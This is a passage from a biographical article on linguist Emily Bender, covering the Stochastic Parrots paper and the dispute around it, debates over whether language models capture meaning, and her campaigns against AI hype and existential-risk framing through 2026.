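Sánchez García and Gasser recount in *Stochastic Parrots* that the authors submitted the paper in October 2020. In November Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, later wrote that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and reducing their biases. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. On 2 December Google replied that it accepted her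 resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says that she had not resigned and that Google fired her. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company.

In the slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), Bender credits three contributors who are not among the paper's named authors: Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

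The dispute made the paper famous before it was published. *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender's list of press coverage, includes an MIT Technology Review article from 4 December 2020 headed "We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google". The authors presented the paper on 10 March 2021, according to UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021).

### Replies on meaning

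Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, and Felix Hill, of the AI company DeepMind, rejected the definition of meaning behind both papers. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), they argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. For example, understanding "uncle" is largely knowing how it relates to "brother", "parent" and "child", and "unicorn" has a meaning though there are no unicorns. On this view, researchers can't tell from a model's training data whether it has captured meaning, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

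This is a good reply to anyone who says that language models capture no meaning at all. It answers the coconut example less well, because a model could get every relation between "coconut", "palm" and "rope" right and still have no link to the objects themselves.

William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen found a weakness in the claim that expressions reveal nothing about what they mean. People seldom state what follows from what they have just said, so few writers continue "I have two cats" with "I have a cat". In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), they proved that if speakers avoid redundancy in this way, a model that had the exact probabilities of texts would contain enough information to determine which sentences follow from which. No real model has those exact probabilities, but the proof shows that text alone contains some information about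 meaning.

Research on the internal workings of models bears on the 2021 paper's statement that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the world. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it a board or the rules. They could still read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal in that position.

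Larger models show something similar. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas, although the word was not in the question. When they replaced that activity with the activity for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A program that had only stored "Dallas" and "Austin" as associated words would not change its answer in this way.

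These representations can be patchy. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, but when they trained it further to predict forces, the law it had apparently learned was not Newton's and changed from one set of examples to another.

In *🎯🦜*, a sympathetic line-by-line reading of the parrot passage, Salvaggio (2026) concedes that a language model may have a model of its own world, built from patterns in how people write, but not a model of the state of our world. This claim is much narrower than the sentence he is defending. He also finds it hard to accept that the generated text reflects no model of the reader's state of mind, since an industry now adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader.

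### Training on more than text

Bender and Koller limited their conclusion to systems that learn from form alone. They accepted that a system with other kinds of data might learn meaning, as far as the data represented what speakers intended. Companies have since added several other kinds of data. Many models train on images together with text, which links the word "coconut" to pictures of coconuts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. Developers also run programs that models write and reward the models when the code passes its tests, which provides information that the Java learner in the 2020 paper lacked.

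Gyges concludes that, by Bender and Koller's test, reinforcement learning gives a model partial grounding (a link between words and things outside language). That seems right, so their argument as stated no longer applies to most leading models.

Bender has not drawn this conclusion. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she writes that the models behind today's chatbots are "at a fundamental level" still only manipulating linguistic form. She discusses human feedback there mainly as labour that companies hide and underpay. Salvaggio supports her view by arguing that a chatbot may be able to look up whether a train has left, but the timetable reaches it as more text, so he thinks little changes at the level of meaning. Yet what that text contains depends on whether the train has left. The octopus had no such connection to the islands and could never check anything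 A told it.

### Mathematics as a test

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. For decades mathematicians had wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the two trivial cases. The paper constructs an operator that doesn't. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (December 2026), on the mathematics blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, describes the result and how Anthropic checked it.

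Results like this refute the prediction that systems built on language models would fail at problems that need reasoning and invention, which is how Bender and Koller described the bear emergency. Bender also suggests that people who credit a model with reasoning may be misinterpreting a program that repeatedly outputs likely next words, somewhat as A does in accepting "Cool idea, great job!" as a real answer. That cannot explain these results, because a proof checker tests each step against fixed rules and does not fill in missing meaning.

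The conceptual claim still stands, for two reasons. Leading models no longer train on form alone, so their achievements cannot show what a model can learn from form alone. And a formal proof is form, which a proof checker can verify without understanding what a Hilbert space is. Someone who defines meaning by communicative intent can accept the proof and still deny that Claude meant anything by it. But a claim compatible with research-level mathematics is no longer much use for predicting what a model will fail to do. The 2021 paper states that language models "only have success in tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", which is a very loose limit if mathematical research is such a task.

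### What the authors say now

Bender and Mitchell returned to the phrase in 2026, Bender in "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions" and Mitchell in "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot". Mitchell applies the phrase to language models, not to the AI systems that companies build around them. She explains that "parroting" refers to how a model learns, by following a text piece by piece and being rewarded for predicting the next piece correctly. It does not mean repeating the training text word for word. She adds that people associate fluent language with intelligence, and that the phrase was a warning against concluding that a fluent program must be intelligent.

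*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* answers that the original phrase was not meant for this, though it grants that the paper's next paragraph warns about readers who see intent where there is none. The essay separates seven claims that people make with the phrase, and rejects outright the claim that language models are just tables of which word tends to follow which. A commenter replies that the 2021 paper never claimed this, only that models predict text from its context, which was true of models before companies added further training. The essay argues that the one claim engineering progress cannot refute is the social claim that nobody can hold a language model to account for what it writes.

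Salvaggio similarly defines a stochastic parrot as a system that produces fluent text without informed intention or accountability. But in *On Flocks* he moves away from using the parrot to describe agents, systems in which language models use other software to carry out tasks. Bender's reason for caution about chatbots also mainly concerns the reader. She says people reflexively make sense of any text by asking what its author must have been trying to convey, even when they know a machine produced it.

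## Public critic of AI hype, 2022 to 2026

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing the company's unreleased chatbot LaMDA, announced that he believed it was sentient. Bender responded within days in a Guardian article, arguing that text that sounds human appeals to our empathy and that even people who work at Google can be taken in by it. Google fired Lemoine that summer.

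In August 2022 Bender began a livestream with Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded after she left Google. They examine an article or a company's announcement for AI hype, Bender's term for claims that overstate what systems sold as AI do or will soon do. The recordings became a podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, named after a television comedy whose characters heckle bad films. The podcast reached its 89th episode in November 2026.

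OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a million people signed up in five days. Journalists wanted someone to explain why its text sounded so human, and Bender had been writing about that for more than two years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), a New York Magazine profile of Bender, reports her reply that people who talk this way are so keen to see intelligence in language models that they lower their estimate of human beings to match.

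Some computational linguists disagreed with her. Weil describes a panel in July 2022 at which Bender argued with Christopher Manning of Stanford, who thinks the contexts in which a word appears can give it meaning. They also disagreed about what to build. Bender wanted useful tools rather than autonomous machines, while Manning thought nobody could stop the technology and less scrupulous people would carry on if others held back. He had a financial stake as a partner in a venture fund for AI companies, but he also wanted laws to regulate AI and did not trust the companies to regulate themselves.

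In September 2023 TIME put Bender on its first list of the hundred most influential people in AI, though she does not consider herself an AI researcher. Policymakers from city officials to the United Nations often consult her, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' short biography of her.

### Existential risk and the "AI pause" letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter focused mainly on existential risk, the risk that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently ends humanity's control over its future. The organisers cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in support.

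Bender objected on Twitter that the letter fed the hype, Fortune (2023) reported. She wrote that the harms she and her co-authors had described were never about AI being too powerful. On 31 March she and her three listed co-authors published a joint statement. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell real from synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* blamed the harms on the people and corporations that deploy these systems, and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. The letter did not surprise the four, who considered the institute behind it longtermist, meaning that it gives great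 weight to the very distant future. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, they said they were dismayed by how many computing professionals had signed.

Bender and Hanna made a similar case that August in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, citing harms such as wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. Bender also suspects AI companies' motives. In May 2026 she told the BBC that their warnings about their own products are part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

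Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, replied in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. Others who work on existential risk point out that many of the warnings come from scientists with no product to sell. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, signed the letter, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Commercial motives cannot explain these warnings, though they may explain what some companies say. Bender's confidence that the dangers are imaginary also rests on a low estimate of what language models can do, which the models have repeatedly exceeded since 2020.

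In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published survey experiments testing whether talk of existential risk from AI distracts people from its present harms. The experiments involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. The experiments did not measure how legislators spend their time, which is a large part of Bender's complaint.

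### What she told Congress

Bender took that complaint to Congress on 18 October 2023, when she testified at a joint hearing of two House science subcommittees. The other witnesses came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the company Scale AI and the Institute for Progress, a think tank (House Science Committee, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, 2023).

In *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender* (2023), Bender advised the members to talk about automation instead of "artificial intelligence" so that they could ask what a company is automating and why, how well the system works for that purpose, and who is accountable for it. She said that talk of malevolent thinking machines deflects attention from people's choices by locating the danger in the technology, and distracts from harm that is already happening.

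Bender compared ChatGPT to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers such as "Signs point to yes". Children learn to ask it only yes-or-no questions, and she thinks ChatGPT's users similarly frame what they type so that they can read the output as an answer. The comparison helps explain what the user contributes, but it is misleading about the program, because ChatGPT's output, unlike the toy's, depends closely on what the user types.

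She recommended that Congress:

- require companies and agencies to tell people when they are looking at synthetic media, or when automated pattern matching has played a part in a decision about them
- require developers to disclose what data they trained a system on and how well it performs
- make clear which person or organisation is accountable for a system's output
- give people a remedy when an automated system harms them
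- fund research in the humanities and social sciences on how technology affects society

A legislator who takes existential risk seriously could vote for all five. But the signatories of the pause letter wanted to stop companies from training dangerous systems, and none of the five would do that.

### The case against the words

Bender also told Congress that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term. Her encyclopedia article of January 2026 traces the term to the proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. John McCarthy and his co-authors needed a label that would tie together diverse problems, appeal to a funder and set them apart from cybernetics. In her view, the term still does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech and match photographs of faces. The shared name suggests one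 flexible machine, but these are separate systems built for separate purposes. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), she told National Geographic that what companies mean by AI is "venture capitalists, please give us money".

The advice to name the particular system is good for anyone drafting a law or buying software. Bender's description fits a protein program and a face-matching program better than it fits the models behind chatbots, because a single chatbot model can now translate, write code, describe photographs and prove theorems.

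She also objects to words that describe software as if it were a person. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), Bender and Nanna Inie, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, suggest replacements. "Speech recognition" becomes "automatic transcription", and "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT", which is clearer about who did what. Other suggestions are more polemical. Bender and Inie would call an AI agent a "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", a phrase they like partly because its acronym is disgusting.

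Critics of human-like wording often warn that it makes people trust software too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues, including Bender, tested this claim in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024). They invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two tutoring apps, and wrote a human-like and a plain description of each product. In the human-like version, a product might "know" or "choose" something, have "neurons", or "tell" the user things. For each pair, participants had to choose between one product described in human-like wording and the other in plain wording, with the wording assigned at random.

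In the first study, 333 people chose both the product they would rather trust for their own use and the one they thought would give its users better output. In the second, 307 people answered only the question about their own use and 314 only the question about output. Across both studies, participants picked the human-like description in 51.0% of 4,985 choices about their own use and 50.9% of 4,968 choices about output. Neither figure differs significantly from 50%. With this many choices, an average effect of more than about three percentage points is unlikely.

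Words about thinking seemed at first to be an exception. In the first study, people deciding for themselves chose the version with such words 56.5% of the time. When the researchers used this wording for other products in the second study, the figure fell to 49.8%. The original products were recommendation systems and personal assistants, and people still leaned towards the human-like versions of these when the wording was about agency instead. The kind of product therefore probably mattered more than the kind of word. Age was the only participant characteristic that made a significant difference, and the group with the strongest preference for human-like wording had only 26 people.

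The experiment doesn't support the idea that human-like descriptions generally raise trust. It doesn't show that they are harmless either, because participants read short pitches for imaginary products and never used one, let alone talked to a chatbot for weeks. Bender can also defend plain wording simply because it is more accurate. But one participant said they would trust a personal assistant with their data "more than any AI", not realising that it was AI. The plain description had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching". Bender had told Congress that people should always know when they are dealing with such systems, but here the more accurate phrase hid that from the participant.

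### The ACL presidency

In 2021 the members of the ACL elected Bender to a series of offices that led to the presidency in 2024. In her presidential address in Bangkok on 14 August 2024, she criticised the influence of AI on her field.

In *ACL Is Not an AI Conference* (2024), Bender distinguished AI from machine learning, which she accepts as a source of useful techniques. She used "AI" to mean a research and commercial field whose members ask how to build machines that think like people or surpass them. This field, she said, attracts billionaires and believers in a "transhuman" future. She said computational linguists ask how languages differ, how well a technique works for a particular task, and whom the result might harm. She added that language processing may be a prerequisite for AI, but that AI is not its only goal.

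She argued that researchers who want to prove a machine intelligent misuse benchmarks and train on datasets so large that they can't be sure the test questions were excluded. She said reviewers demand comparisons with the best commercial models, whose makers keep the training data secret, and dismiss papers that don't use LLMs, that study one language in detail, or that make only carefully limited claims. She listed papers from that year's conference that she thought had nothing to do with AI, including one on speech recognition for Mvskoke, a Native American language.

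Yoav Goldberg, who had criticised the stochastic parrots paper in 2021, replied the same day. In *ACL is not an AI Conference (?)*, Goldberg (2024) agreed with her title and her list of good research practices. But he thought she had attacked a straw man, because most academics in AI don't hold the ideas she ascribed to the field. He wrote that there are hardly any academic AI conferences by her definition. He also found her view of language too narrow, arguing that research on reasoning belongs in NLP because people reason in language. He thought researchers often need to compare their work with commercial models to make a convincing case, and that reviewers could reasonably demand this unless it had no bearing on the argument. He wanted better tools for inspecting huge datasets because he thought scale clearly helps.

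Goldberg added that the ACL is not a computational linguistics conference, because papers that use computers to answer questions about language have a hard time getting in. ChangeLing Lab's *Is ACL an AI (or NLP or CL) Conference?*, written by a computational linguist, disagrees with both Bender and Goldberg. It says that many computational linguists take part and benefit from meeting people in NLP and machine learning. It also calls Bender's contrast a category error, since "AI" is a marketing term and no conference could be about it. Bender had herself told Congress that "AI" is a marketing term.

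The same linguist had run into the reviewing problem when a reviewer gave a paper of theirs a very low score because its machine-learning methods were well known, even though those methods had settled a theoretical question about the languages. In that case, as in many others, a senior reviewer with a broader view intervened. Goldberg's straw-man objection is a fair criticism of Bender's slides about billionaires, but Bender's complaint about reviewers doesn't depend on those slides.

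Philip Resnik, a computational linguist at the University of Maryland, made much the same complaint without attacking AI researchers' beliefs. In his keynote at the ACL conference in July 2026, which he summarises in Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote* (2026), he said the field was suffering a "success catastrophe". He said researchers neglect what earlier generations learned, treat language as a way to get data in and out of AI systems, and put preparing students for industry jobs ahead of adding to knowledge. He also said that papers that use an LLM to raise a score have overwhelmed peer review. Resnik accepts that LLMs are now part of the field, but fears that ACL will become just another machine-learning conference if its members work on nothing else. The blog's own comment is more hopeful, since research communities have often shrunk almost to nothing and then grown again.

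### *The AI Con*

On 25 March 2025, Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI at the Computer History Museum in California about whether chatbots understand language. Bubeck had led a 2023 study that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. Bender argued, as she had since 2020, that chatbots do not understand language.

Two months later, Bender and Hanna (2025) published *The AI Con*, a broader case for general readers. They argue that companies use exaggerated claims about AI to justify cutting secure jobs and replacing public services with cheap automation. They expect AI to make many jobs worse rather than abolish them, as employers lay people off and hire some back on lower pay to fix the software's mistakes. They reject predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most intellectual work. In their view, people who promise a paradise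 built on AGI and people who fear extinction spread the same hype, since both assume that immensely powerful AI is coming. They argue in *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine* that the hype is as old as the research. They advise readers to question such claims, refuse the products where they can, and laugh at the sales talk.

Tyler Austin Harper wrote favourably about the book in The Atlantic in June 2025, though he defended a milder version of its title. He takes "con" to mean that AI isn't the thinking machine its developers advertise, though it may still be remarkable and useful. The book's warning about work does not depend on the technology being bad. Employees are at risk if a manager wrongly believes that software can do their jobs, and at greater risk if the manager is right. As models improve, "con" becomes less accurate, but the worry about who gains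 from the technology becomes more serious.

### Resistance in 2026

By 2026 Bender was arguing against any compromise over the use of these systems. On 28 August Bender (2026) posted a link to a new newsletter article with a call for "firm 'AI' resistance". In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Decca Muldowney, a journalist who has been writer-in-residence at DAIR, criticise people who acknowledge the harms but still defend responsible use (Bender and Muldowney, 2026). Some of these people say they check every output and are not losing their skills, and Bender and Muldowney ask how they could know. Others point to scientific discoveries made with AI, but Bender and Muldowney answer that news reports often obscure which technology was used.

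They recommend judging each technology separately. Optical character recognition, which turns a picture of a page into text, helps many researchers and journalists, and they see no reason why its users should have to defend chatbots. But by the same reasoning, each use of a language model deserves its own judgement, and some uses may pass. They answer that calling the products "not all bad" helps the companies that sell them. Barcott (2026), a journalist who edits the newsletter The AI Humanist, discussed Bender's advice on resisting AI and found that he could not simply refuse AI, because he has to earn a living and, as a writer, wants to understand a technology that is disrupting so much.

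Bender and Hanna continued their attacks on AI hype on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. In *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), they criticized essays about "superhuman AI" by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg, and Altman's announcement that the singularity had already begun. After the US elections in November, they turned to politics. According to the description of *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), the results were a rejection of data centres and of AI's promoters, and leading Democrats responded by moving closer to the technology industry and to "AI safety" "grifters". They also attack the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, the bill the episode's title refers to. "Grifters" is an accusation of bad faith, which the pause letter's academic signatories have done little to deserve. It also groups people who want to restrain the industry with the industry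 itself.

The Seattle television station KIRO 7 interviewed Bender on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. In *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), she worried that the new money would buy influence over officials and steer regulation towards hypothetical dangers. She wanted regulators to listen instead to people with data centres in their communities and to workers who lose their jobs "because their boss says a machine can do their job".
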